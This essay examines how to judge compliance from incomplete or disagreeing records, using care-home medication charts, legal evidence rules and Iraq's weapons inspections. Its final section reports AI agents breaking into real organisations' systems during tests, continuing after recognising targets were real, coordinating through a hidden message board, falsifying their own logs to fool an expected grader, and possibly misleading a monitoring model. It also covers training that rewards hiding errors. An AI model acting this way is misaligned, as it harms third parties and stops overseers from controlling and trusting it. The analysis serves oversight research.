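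Criado deals with this in an appendix on devices that sometimes fail to observe things. The monitor no longer assumes that earlier facts still hold, and uses only what it currently senses and the effects of actions it has just observed. It also stops issuing the two verdicts that rely on something being absent from its record, and keeps the two that rely on something it observed. (Criado writes that the monitor can no longer detect fulfilled "permissions", but evidently means prohibitions.) These changes keep the monitor sound if its devices only miss things, but do not protect it from a sensor that is stuck at "on".

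This is stricter than necessary if the monitor can tell where the record has gaps, as it could with the robot swarm's numbered events. Taleb and colleagues discuss cases where the monitor knows exactly where an event is missing, so it can consider every event that might fill the gap. If the care home's dispenser reliably logs its own breakdowns, the manager can still treat a missing release as proof when no breakdown is logged.

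The appendix also changes how the owner chooses devices. It multiplies the value of a set by the probability that every device in it works:

value = v(S) × Π (1 − failure(r)), over every device r in S

This can lead to a poor choice. Suppose the smart home's owner can afford both devices, r1 never fails, and r2 fails 12% of the time. Without failures, r1 alone has a value of 8/3 and the pair has a value of 3. The formula gives 2.67 for r1 alone and 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 for the pair, so an owner who followed it would leave r2 out. But r1 works just as well when r2 has failed, and r2 would let the monitor detect most violations of n3. A better measure would average the pair's value over the cases where r2 works and where it fails, which gives 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 8/3 = 2.96.

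### When two logs disagree

Two unreliable records of the same action may contradict each other. For example, the chart may have a signature for the resident's tablet when the dispenser has no record of releasing it. Either the worker signed for a dose she did not give, or the dispenser failed to log a dose she gave.

*Monitoring Compliance Policies over Incomplete and Disagreeing Logs* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2012) addresses this problem with a policy language that has three truth values: true, false and unknown. "Unknown" covers events that a broken logging system may have missed and events on which logs disagree. A policy can also specify what should happen when something is unknown. For instance, the care home could require a manager to visit the resident whenever the chart and the dispenser disagree.

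This approach has the advantage of needing no probabilities. If the chart and the dispenser conflict on whether Anna gave the tablet, but both show that Ben gave it, the statement "Anna or Ben gave the tablet" is true whatever Anna did. If they conflict on Anna and both show that Ben did not give it, the truth of the statement is unknown.

A manager who knows the error rates can estimate how likely it is that a dose was missed. Suppose workers miss 5% of doses, sign for 95% of the doses they give, and sign for 20% of those they miss. The dispenser fails to log 1% of the tablets that workers take from it, and it never logs a release that did not happen. Out of 10,000 doses, about 100 missed doses and 90 given doses will have a signature but no logged release. Slightly more than half of the doses with this mismatch were therefore missed. This assumes that errors in the two records are independent.

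Taleb and colleagues found that some methods for uncertain records return a cautious range of possible verdicts, some return a probability, and others return a single verdict. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring Under Uncertainties and Assumptions* describes a monitor that accepts imprecise or missing inputs and lets users state their assumptions about the run. Adding true assumptions can make the verdicts more precise.

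### Choosing whom to trust

Some disagreements arise because the people who keep the records have an interest in the verdict. Modgil, Oren and colleagues, in *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, give the example of a buyer's finance department that must pay a supplier within seven days of hearing that the goods are in stock. They consider two ways to monitor payment:

- **The supplier reports when the money arrives.** It can take the money and keep quiet, and the finance department is then punished for a payment it made.
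- **The finance department sends a message that it has paid.** It can send the message without paying and escape punishment.

The first arrangement is prone to lost records and the second to false ones. A supplier's silence is not evidence if it would stay silent whether or not the money arrived, and neither is a finance department's claim to have paid if it would make that claim either way.

Modgil and colleagues therefore require the parties to agree in advance on what counts as fulfilling or violating each norm and on whom they trust to observe and report it. In the example, they could agree that money in the supplier's account counts as payment and that a trusted observer will check the account. The recorded agreement also makes it harder for either side to contest a sanction.

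Such an agreement gives the parties a shared basis for a verdict, but the observer's reports may still be wrong. Even an honest observer can miss a payment, so the parties also need to know the observer's capture rate. In the care home, the worker who gives the tablet usually signs for it too, which puts her in the same position as the finance department. The manager could ask a colleague to witness each dose and add a second signature, but a colleague who signed without looking would add no evidence.

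## What to do when the verdict is unknown

At noon the manager has a blank box and no proof that the worker gave or missed the dose, but she still has to decide what to do. She could reprimand the worker, ask what happened, or give the resident another tablet. The verdict is "unknown" in each case, but the decisions differ because the consequences of a mistake differ. If the resident did get her dose, asking does little harm, a reprimand is unjust, and a second tablet could be dangerous.

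People who agree on a verdict can still disagree about what to do, because a verdict depends only on the evidence and a decision also depends on how bad a mistake would be. In March 2003, the Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that members of the UN Security Council seemed to agree that Iraq had not fully cooperated in disarming. They disagreed on whether to continue inspections or go to war.

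### Three policies

An organisation can decide in advance how to treat unknown verdicts. It can presume that the agent complied, presume that the agent violated the norm, or require the agent to prove compliance.

In the earlier example of 1,000 doses and a capture rate of 0.9, 145 boxes are blank, 50 for missed doses and 95 for doses that workers gave. Suppose workers can prove they gave 60 of those 95, perhaps because a colleague was in the room, and that they produce convincing false evidence for 5 of the 50 they missed.

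| Policy | Sanctions for doses that workers gave | Missed doses without a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Presume compliance | 0 | 50 |
| Presume violation | 95 | 0 |
| Require proof of compliance | 35 | 5 |

Criado's monitor in effect presumes compliance, since it applies a sanction only after detecting a violation. This protects the innocent, which matters most when sanctions are severe. But if the target is not a controlled action, nobody is punished for neglecting a duty, and workers may learn that they can skip doses without being punished. The presumption should apply only to sanctions. If the manager recorded the 145 doses as given, or paid a bonus for them, she would be treating the lack of a detected violation as proof that the doses were given.

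Presuming a violation makes sense when missing one could be disastrous and the response is mild or easy to reverse. An airline might ground an aircraft because its log has no entry for a required inspection, even though the mechanics probably did the work. Punishing people on this presumption is harsh, because it holds them responsible for every fault in the recording system.

Requiring agents to prove compliance is useful because they often know more about their own conduct than the monitor does, and it gives them a reason to keep evidence. This policy suits obligations better than prohibitions. A worker who gave a tablet needs only one reliable witness to clear herself, but a worker suspected of opening the medicines cupboard at night would have to account for the whole night, as would a monitor trying to prove that she hadn't opened it.

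### How probable a violation has to be

If the manager can estimate the probability of a violation, she can choose case by case. Let p be that probability, F the cost of sanctioning someone who complied, and M the cost of letting a violation pass. A sanction has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. The sanction is the better choice when

(1 − p)F < pM

which is the same as

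p > F / (F + M)

Suppose correct decisions do no harm and a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed violation. The manager should then punish only if the probability of a violation is above 90%. If the monitor records 99% of the doses that are taken, and 5% of doses are missed, a blank box means a missed dose 84% of the time. This is below the threshold, so the manager should not punish anyone for a blank box.

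Suppose workers miss 500 of 10,000 doses and give another 95 without recording them. If a wrongful sanction counts as nine times as bad as a missed violation, punishing someone for every blank produces a loss of 95 × 9 = 855, while punishing nobody produces a loss of 500 × 1 = 500. A blank alone would justify a sanction only if the capture rate, the share of given doses that workers record, were at least slightly above 99.4%.

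The threshold is lower for milder responses. If the harm of asking an innocent worker what happened is only 0.1, and the harm of failing to ask about a real missed dose is 1, the threshold is about 9%. The manager should ask about every blank even at a capture rate of 0.9, where the probability that a blank is a missed dose is 34.5%. Gunther, a philosopher of law, derives a judge's threshold for finding guilt similarly, by minimising expected "justice costs", and considers how severe an undeserved punishment would be.

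Courts use fixed standards instead. In American civil cases, the claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. This is a threshold of 50%, which the formula gives if both mistakes are equally bad. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

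That threshold does not ensure that ten guilty people escape for every innocent person punished. If 1,000 defendants each had a 92% probability of guilt, a court that applied it would convict them all. About 80 would be innocent, and no guilty person would escape.

*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) criticises the usual reasons for these standards. High stakes do not by themselves justify a high threshold, because they often make mistaken acquittals worse as well as mistaken convictions. If both harms grow by the same factor, the threshold stays the same. Kaplow compares courts with doctors, who would not decide whether to operate by asking only if the patient is more than 50% likely to be ill. They would also consider what surgery would do to the sick and the healthy.

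Kaplow focuses mainly on how the standard affects what people do beforehand. A low standard may discourage useful activity, as when doctors avoid high-risk patients for fear of being sued, and a high one weakens deterrence. He argues that a higher standard can even increase false convictions. This could happen if weaker deterrence led to more offences, and each offence started an inquiry that might end with the wrong person convicted.

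The care home could see a similar effect if workers notice that nobody is punished for a blank. Suppose the share of missed doses rises from 5% to 10%. With the capture rate still at 0.99, a blank now means a missed dose about 92% of the time, which exceeds the manager's threshold. If she starts punishing blanks and workers become more careful, the probability may drop below 90% again. A manager who bases a policy on last year's figures therefore has to consider how the policy will change the rate of missed doses.

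Ross (2024) examines whether legal proof is simply a matter of probability, focusing on the proof paradox. Suppose 99 of the 100 people who entered a storeroom stole something, and no evidence distinguishes the honest one. Each person is 99% likely to be a thief, but many people would object to convicting any of them on that basis. The manager's 84% depends partly on how often other workers miss doses, so it raises the same worry to a lesser degree.

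### Record-keeping as a second duty

A manager who can't prove that staff missed a dose may be able to prove that they broke a different norm. Suppose the care home requires an entry for every dose by nine o'clock, either a signature or a note explaining why the resident did not get it. Making an entry is a controlled action. As long as nobody can erase entries, a blank box at nine proves that the staff broke the record-keeping norm. The manager still doesn't know whether they also failed to give the tablet.

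If the second norm requires workers to sign only for doses they give, a blank box proves only that they broke one of the two norms, either by not giving the tablet or by giving it without signing. It does not prove that they broke the second norm, because they may have had nothing to sign for.

A rule to log every opening of the medicines cupboard is hard to enforce, because an empty log could mean either that nobody opened the cupboard or that someone opened it without logging it. A rule to count the tablets at the end of every shift works better. The count is due whether or not anyone opened the cupboard, so a missing count is always a violation.

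A duty of this kind lets the manager impose a sanction without estimating probabilities. It also gives workers a reason to make entries, which raises the capture rate and makes the remaining blanks stronger evidence of missed doses.

The burden falls mainly on people who did the underlying work. In the example, 95 of the 145 blanks were for doses that residents received, so about two thirds of the sanctions for poor records would go to workers who gave the tablet. Writing entries also takes time, and workers on the busiest shifts are probably the most likely to forget.

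The penalty for a blank is also hard to set. If it is much smaller than the penalty for missing a dose, a worker who missed one does better to leave a blank than to admit it. If the two penalties are equal, the home treats a forgotten signature as seriously as a forgotten dose. In either case, a worker can avoid both penalties by signing for a dose she never gave, as nurses on the hospital drug rounds often did. A home that punishes blanks therefore also needs a way to detect false signatures.

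### Missing entries in American courts

American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Business records are an exception, and Rule 803(7) of the Federal Rules of Evidence extends the exception to entries missing from them. The rule, as printed in Carolina Academic Press' *2019 Cumulative Supplement* (2019), lets a party offer a missing entry "to prove that the matter did not occur or exist".

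The business must have regularly kept records of such matters. North Carolina's similar rule, quoted in the UNC School of Government's *Absence of Records*, requires that a record of that kind "was regularly made and preserved". The rule excludes the evidence if the circumstances suggest that the record is untrustworthy.

This resembles the condition on controlled actions but is weaker, since a regular practice can have exceptions. Suppose a care home's staff fail to give 5% of doses and sign for 95% of the doses they do give, which a court might well call regular. Only 51% of blanks would then be missed doses, which barely meets the civil standard and falls far short of proof.

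The rule can be weaker because it determines only whether a court may consider the missing entry. The judge or jury still has to decide how much the missing entry shows, and can compare it with other evidence. Criado's monitor has no second stage, so its condition has to be strict enough to justify the verdict by itself.

The reasons for trusting business records also concern habits rather than physical checkpoints. *Business Records* quotes the drafters of the federal rules, who cited systematic checking, regular routines that make people precise, businesses' reliance on their own records, and employees' duty to record accurately. These make omissions less likely, but workers can still break a habit or neglect a duty.

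An entry must also date from around the time of the event, which many of the late entries on the Belgian wards might not.

Rule 803(7) requires more than relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes one common account, in which any evidence that shifts the odds between the two sides' hypotheses is relevant. A blank on a chart that records only half of all doses would be relevant on that account, but it would probably fail the rule's requirement that records be regularly kept.

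Under Rule 803(10) on public records, as printed in U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2012), a witness may testify that a diligent search failed to find a record. The testimony can show that the record does not exist. It can also show that the event did not happen, but only if the office regularly kept records of such events. In the care home, the first would be proving that nobody signed, and the second would be proving that nobody gave the tablet.

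Requiring a diligent search also guards against overlooking a record that exists. For example, a manager who finds no signature should check that she has the right chart.

### When somebody loses the record

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic records. The 2015 text, reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, applies to information that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost by failing to take reasonable steps, if nobody can restore or replace it. According to JD Supra's *The Rules of Preservation*, the official notes clarify that these steps need not be perfect.

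If the loss harms the other side's case, the court can order measures to repair the harm. But the court may assume that the lost information was unfavorable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it (Allman, 2024).

Intent matters for the same reason it did with the recorder that some offenders unplugged at night. A careless company may lose emails that help its case at the same rate as emails that harm it, so the loss is not evidence about what they contained. A company that deletes emails to keep them from an opponent probably expects them to harm its case.

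Before the 2015 change, several federal appeals courts had held that negligence could be enough for an adverse inference (*Rule 37(e)*, 2015). The new rule ended this for electronic information but left the law on physical evidence as it was. A care home that carelessly lost a paper chart could therefore still face an adverse inference, while one that carelessly lost an electronic chart would not, although carelessness is equally weak evidence in both cases.

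Rule 37(e) resembles the controlled-action condition less than Rule 803(7) does. Nobody has to show that the lost files recorded every relevant action, because the court draws its inference from the motive for destroying them. Record-keeping is still a separate duty under the rule, since a court can respond to a breach without deciding what the missing record would have shown.

### Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons

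After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons under international supervision. Iraq later said it had destroyed many of them on its own that summer, and that most of the documents were gone too. UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq from November 2002 until the invasion of March 2003, had to assess this claim.

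Iraq had a duty to destroy its weapons under supervision, and by its own account it had broken that duty. Supervised destruction would have been a controlled action, because inspectors would have recorded each item as Iraq destroyed it. Without supervision, a weapon missing from the UN's list of destroyed items might still exist, so the inspectors did not know whether Iraq had also kept any weapons.

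Hans Blix, the commission's head, described one gap to the Security Council in *An Update on Inspection* (2003). Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

The inspectors could not count any remaining bombs, so for this calculation they could only compare two Iraqi accounts of past use. If the air force document omitted some attacks, fewer bombs were left over, or none. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) warned against concluding that the 1,000 tonnes existed, but did not exclude the possibility.

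By then the commission had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, almost always with prompt access. It had found no banned chemical or biological weapons apart from a few empty chemical munitions. Blix acknowledged that the inspectors did not know "every cave and corner" of Iraq, so finding no weapons could not prove that there were none.

The inspectors could reach a definite verdict where they had positive evidence. Iraq was not allowed missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, but it had tested one, the Al Samoud 2, at up to 183 kilometres. Experts from several countries agreed that the missile was banned. Iraq's nuclear status was also clearer, since the IAEA (2003), the UN's nuclear agency, reported that no disarmament issues remained unresolved as of December 1998.

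Iraqi officials argued that without evidence against them they should be presumed innocent. Blix replied that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none. He applied the third policy, under which Iraq had to hand over any remaining weapons or provide credible evidence that they were gone. He said it was not the inspectors' job to find that evidence.

A demand for proof is unfair if the agent can't tell what would satisfy it. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) therefore sorted about 100 open questions into 29 groups and suggested what Iraq could do to resolve each. The commission believed the Security Council wanted these steps defined partly to protect Iraq from new demands once it had met the first ones.

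In March, UNMOVIC argued that Iraq, with such a highly developed administration, should have been able to produce more documents. This resembles the reasoning behind Rule 803(7), which counts a missing record as evidence if people regularly kept such records. But if Iraq had destroyed the files in 1991, as it claimed, they would have been missing whether or not any weapons survived.

In the White House's *Denial and Deception* (2003), the president's spokesman said Blix's February briefing showed that the world had no confidence that Iraq had disarmed, and added that "that's what this is about". Blix had said that confidence required evidence, but a lack of confidence in Iraq's disarmament is compatible with an "unknown" verdict, and a decision to go to war must also account for the consequences of being wrong. UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security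 Council* (2003) reported that in June, after the invasion, Blix repeated that nobody should conclude that something exists "just because it is unaccounted for".

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion, concluded that the country had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Its *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD* (2004) mentions a small number of old, abandoned munitions and no credible signs that Iraq had made more. The group could not examine every arms depot, so its conclusion was a judgement based on sites, documents and interviews, not proof that nothing was left.

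The Iraq Survey Group's findings on anthrax separate the two duties even more clearly. According to its *Bulk BW Agents*, Iraq had probably broken its duty to disclose by failing to declare thousands of litres. The group saw only a very small chance that Iraq still had any of it in 2003, although it found no evidence that would settle the matter.

It also learned that staff had dumped deactivated anthrax within sight of a presidential palace. The main reason they gave for not declaring the site was fear that the regime would find out. People who could have helped show that Iraq had got rid of its anthrax therefore had a strong reason to stay silent, whether or not any was left.

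## Monitoring AI agents from partial records

In 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that agents they had been testing had entered other organisations' computers without permission. Some of these break-ins had happened weeks or months earlier. The companies had records of the agents' actions but had not yet searched those records for break-ins.

An AI agent here is a language model that can use tools. The model writes a request, such as a command to run or a web page to fetch. Another program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. A transcript records these exchanges, often with the model's written reasoning.

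### What a gateway controls

A developer can send all of an agent's tool calls through a gateway, a program that forwards each call to its tool and records it. If the agent has no other way to use the tools, tool calls are controlled actions, and a missing entry proves that the agent did not make the call.

Most norms concern the effects of a tool call, which the gateway may not record. For example, the gateway may record that an agent ran a script, but not that the script sent a file to ten other computers or started a job that continues after the agent has finished. Running a script is then a controlled action, while sending a file is not. Similarly, an entry for a payment shows only that the agent requested it. The monitor needs the tool's reply or the bank's records to know whether the money moved.

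File, network and server logs work like the sensors in Criado's model, since each gives the monitor facts about one part of the system. They are most useful for activity the gateway doesn't record, but they usually cover only the developer's own equipment. If an agent acts on someone else's server, the developer may have only the request and the reply, while the server's owner may have a log that the developer never sees.

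### Three rules for an agent

Suppose a company gives its agent three rules. The agent must get a person's approval before making a payment, it must not contact any outside host (a computer beyond the company's network) during a run, and it must delete a user's data by a deadline.

| Rule | To report a violation, the monitor needs | To report fulfilment, the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before payment | a record of the payment, and a complete record of approvals with none before it | a record of the approval, and a complete record of payments with none before it |
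| No outside host | one accurate record of contact | a complete record of every route out, for the whole run, with no contact |
| Deletion by the deadline | a complete record of deletions with none in time, or proof that the data were still there at the deadline | an accurate record that somebody deleted the data in time |

The first rule prohibits paying until somebody approves, so the monitor can report a violation only if it knows that nobody had approved before the payment. If managers can approve only by pressing a button in the gateway, the monitor can check this in the gateway's log. If they can also approve by phone, the monitor's verdict on a payment without a logged approval is "unknown".

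To report that the agent waited, the monitor needs a complete record of payments. The company's bank statement lists every payment from its own account, but an agent may find money elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which its model Claude tried several ways to get money for a phone number. All failed, but if one had worked, Anthropic's bank statement might not have shown the payment.

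The network log can prove compliance with the second rule only if it covers every connection. A machine with no network connection would be better evidence, because an agent on it could not contact anyone, but somebody has to check that the machine is cut off. In the tests that Anthropic describes, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, but neither Anthropic nor the partner running the tests knew this. A monitor that accepted "no internet access" as a rule about the world would have ruled out the true history and reported that Claude had contacted nobody.

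An agent can also reach a host through an intermediary. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that collected health statistics through third-party browsing and download services. A network log might then record only the service, so the company has to decide whether the rule covers indirect contact and, if so, get the service's records too.

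An accurate deletion record that covers every copy proves that the company fulfilled the third rule, but copies may exist where the company doesn't expect them. Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei* reports that OpenAI identified 53 cases in which its agents had uploaded ChatGPT users' pictures to outside image-hosting services. OpenAI said that it had removed most of the material and was working to delete the rest. A complete log of deletions on OpenAI's own servers would not have covered these copies.

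If the gateway has no record of a deletion, an engineer or a scheduled clean-up may still have removed the data. It is simpler to check whether the data still exists when the deadline passes. If it does, and nobody could have restored it from a backup, it was not deleted. If the data is gone, it was deleted, but a check made a week late cannot show whether that happened in time.

### The Medicare portal

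In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release. One task was to find how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published figures, but it gained non-public access to a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

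The access took place on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. The team was reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after another incident. OpenAI therefore had a record of the access for about eight weeks before it recognised what it had. It took another four weeks to notify Services Australia, which runs the portal, by writing to a public inbox on 10 September.

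The agency had its own logs but learned of the access from this email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that an investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the access. Once the agency's staff knew what to look for, they confirmed the vulnerability and searched their logs for anything the model had done that OpenAI had not reported.

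OpenAI's early account of what the model took was wrong about credentials. In the September email, the security team wrote that its review had found "no evidence" that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Eight days later, a briefing for the responsible minister repeated the statement about credentials. But on 28 September, according to IT-Online, OpenAI listed credentials among the data the model had retrieved. The email may have accurately described what the review had found by then. Anyone who took it to mean that the credentials were safe made the same mistake as a manager who reads "unknown" as "complied".

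IT-Online's account gives two versions of OpenAI's statement about patient records. In one, OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records, and in the other, the model did not access them. The second is a verdict that requires a complete record of what the model did on the portal. A transcript could provide that record if it contains every command and reply and if nothing the model left on the server kept running afterwards.

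At another agency, investigators knew what the agents had done but not whether it was forbidden. OpenAI's agents had retrieved survey statistics and configuration details from a health reporting system in Victoria. OpenAI considered it unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's access policies. More evidence about the agents' actions could not settle this, because the monitor does not fully know what the norm forbids.

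The list of affected sites was also provisional. OpenAI's September statement covered four agencies, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a notice from the company about a sixth government site. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. At the same inquiry, Anthropic said a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. The strength of that assurance depends on which runs the transcripts cover and how reliably the reviewers would have recognised such an interaction.

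Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Services Australia could have closed the portal in August knowing only that somebody had found a way in, without a complete list of what the model had read.

### Break-ins that took a day to find

Anthropic began its own review on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's staff examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day they had identified three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest happened in April.

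Claude had been doing exercises in which a model must find a piece of secret information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The transcripts let the reviewers establish a good deal:

- In four runs, Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- In another run, it published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
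- In the last, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Some of these facts could be established only from outside records. Claude could not have known which 15 systems would run its package, and it did not know that one of the affected companies existed. A transcript shows an agent's actions and the responses it received, so it can omit effects elsewhere even when it includes every tool call.

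The victims' records did not help start the investigation. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A search found the evidence in a day, so the delay of up to three months came from not searching earlier.

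The July account described what Anthropic understood at that point, when the company was still trying to contact the third organisation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, reports that a deeper analysis was still under way. It also mentions a different case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online. A record of contact with an outside host would not prove a violation in that case, because contact was allowed. The monitor would have to know which actions the testers had authorised.

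### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack left far more evidence. OpenAI let three outside investigators study it, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

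The investigators relied on a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for mentions of the board.

To find out how much the transcripts covered, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most of the transcripts were missing some of the agent's actions, so the transcripts contained a little over 90% of board activity.

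This is the same method as watching drug rounds and then checking the chart, and it has similar limits. A sample of 100 cannot establish a capture rate much above 97%. The sample also came from the board, so it cannot measure what agents did elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had exchanged files through other services. They believed this was a small minority of the communication, but an agent that used only those services might appear in neither record.

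The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only approximate times for the start and end of each run. The investigators estimated when each action happened and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Anyone comparing an agent's payments with a separate log of approvals would face the same difficulty, since an error of a few minutes could reverse the apparent order of a payment and its approval.

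In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified entries so that the log showed a different command from the one that ran. Each false entry records an action that did not happen and omits one that did, so none of the four verdict rules is sound for that part of the log. All the successful fakes that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. However, their automated search had missed several, including some by the agent that started the board, and the count would not include any fake that left no sign.

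The investigators also considered whether agents had altered the board. They saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never succeed, and thought it unlikely that OpenAI's copy of the board had changed in any way that mattered. They could not rule it out, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. To avoid this doubt, a developer has to copy each entry, as soon as the agent acts, to a place the agents cannot reach.

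Several questions lay outside the investigation, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether agents had used the board to attack anyone else, and what happened after 13 July. The investigators could not run the model that made up about 95% of the agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR wants in such cases, including the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of training data. Running the model again would show what it tends to do in similar situations, but would not fill a gap in the record of what it did in July.

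*OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner* (Metz and Stone) reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May, before the attack, that models under test were reaching the open internet. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

### Training agents on what a rater sees

The agents faked their transcripts because they believed the program grading their work would check the transcripts for cheating. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI's program made no such check. An agent that expects to be judged by a record has a reason to alter it, and training can create that reason unintentionally.

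Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate what a model does and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) examines what happens when raters see only part of the model's behaviour. In its examples, an agent carries out tasks on a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log file of the output.

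Suppose the agent succeeds at 70 tasks out of 100. If its error messages appear in the log, the rater approves only the 70 tasks with clean logs. If it hides the messages, all 100 logs look clean, and a rater who treats a clean log as a sign of success approves every task. Training then favours hiding errors, although the agent still completes only 70 tasks. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the rater systematically overestimates how well the agent did. The rater has made the closed-world assumption about errors, which is safe only if every error leaves a message.

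A suspicious rater can remove the advantage of hiding errors. If she expects 30 of the 100 clean logs to hide a failure and gives each one a score of 0.7, hiding earns 70 points, the same as leaving the errors visible. But suspicion can also distort training. If she doubts the ordinary logs of successful tasks too, the agent scores better by filling them with detailed output that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the agent is honest but does its work in a worse way to avoid being underrated.

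Both effects change how reliable the log is as evidence. Before training, a developer might find that the log records 99% of the agent's errors. If training then rewards clean logs, that figure no longer applies. Measuring it again requires a record that did not influence the ratings, such as a direct check of whether the software the agent installed works.

The Hugging Face agents fit this pattern because they tried to manage what they thought a judge would see. This is only weak evidence that ratings cause such behaviour, since the investigators did not study how the models learned it.

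### Language models as monitors

Nobody can read a thousand transcripts that each run to millions of words, so developers increasingly need programs to read them. Research by He and colleagues explored whether language models could detect norm violations. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider this approach promising for monitoring AI agents.

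Wijk and colleagues had to rely on this approach at a large scale, using agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search the transcripts. The search used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made several kinds of errors. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project but did not make clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive.

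A language model can therefore miss a violation that is in the log or report one that is not, even if the log is perfect. False reports are easier to correct than misses. If the model has to cite the entry that shows a violation, a person or a simple program can check that entry, and the monitor reports only what the check confirms. When the model finds nothing, there is no entry to check, so "no violation found" is at best as reliable as the model's capture rate. A developer could estimate that rate by adding known violations to a set of transcripts and counting how many the model finds.

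This estimate would be too high if the model deliberately overlooked some violations. GPT-5.6 Sol itself accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them in its analysis. They did not notice it doing so, but were not confident that they would have. Using a different model as the monitor would reduce the risk that it favors the agents, though two models can still miss the same violations.

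### What the agent meant to do

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that detecting violations is not enough, because an institution should respond differently to intentional and unintentional ones. They call intentional violation disobedience and distinguish four types:

| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | a driverless taxi speeds to arrive sooner | sanction |
| Justified exception | the taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical help | no sanction |
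| Civil disobedience | activists openly post banned images to get the ban changed | sanction, and a note that the rule may need reform |
| Trolling | a car always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines | sanction, with no effect on reform |

A speed camera would record the same thing in both taxi cases, so the proposed system detects the violation first and then assesses the agent's reasons. This fits Criado's definition of a norm, under which an agent can violate a norm regardless of what it believed. A monitor can therefore soundly report "violated" while reporting "unknown" for the agent's intention.

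Anthropic's incidents show why the second question matters. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but continued. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if so, but convinced itself that everything was simulated. An experimental model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after breaking into it.

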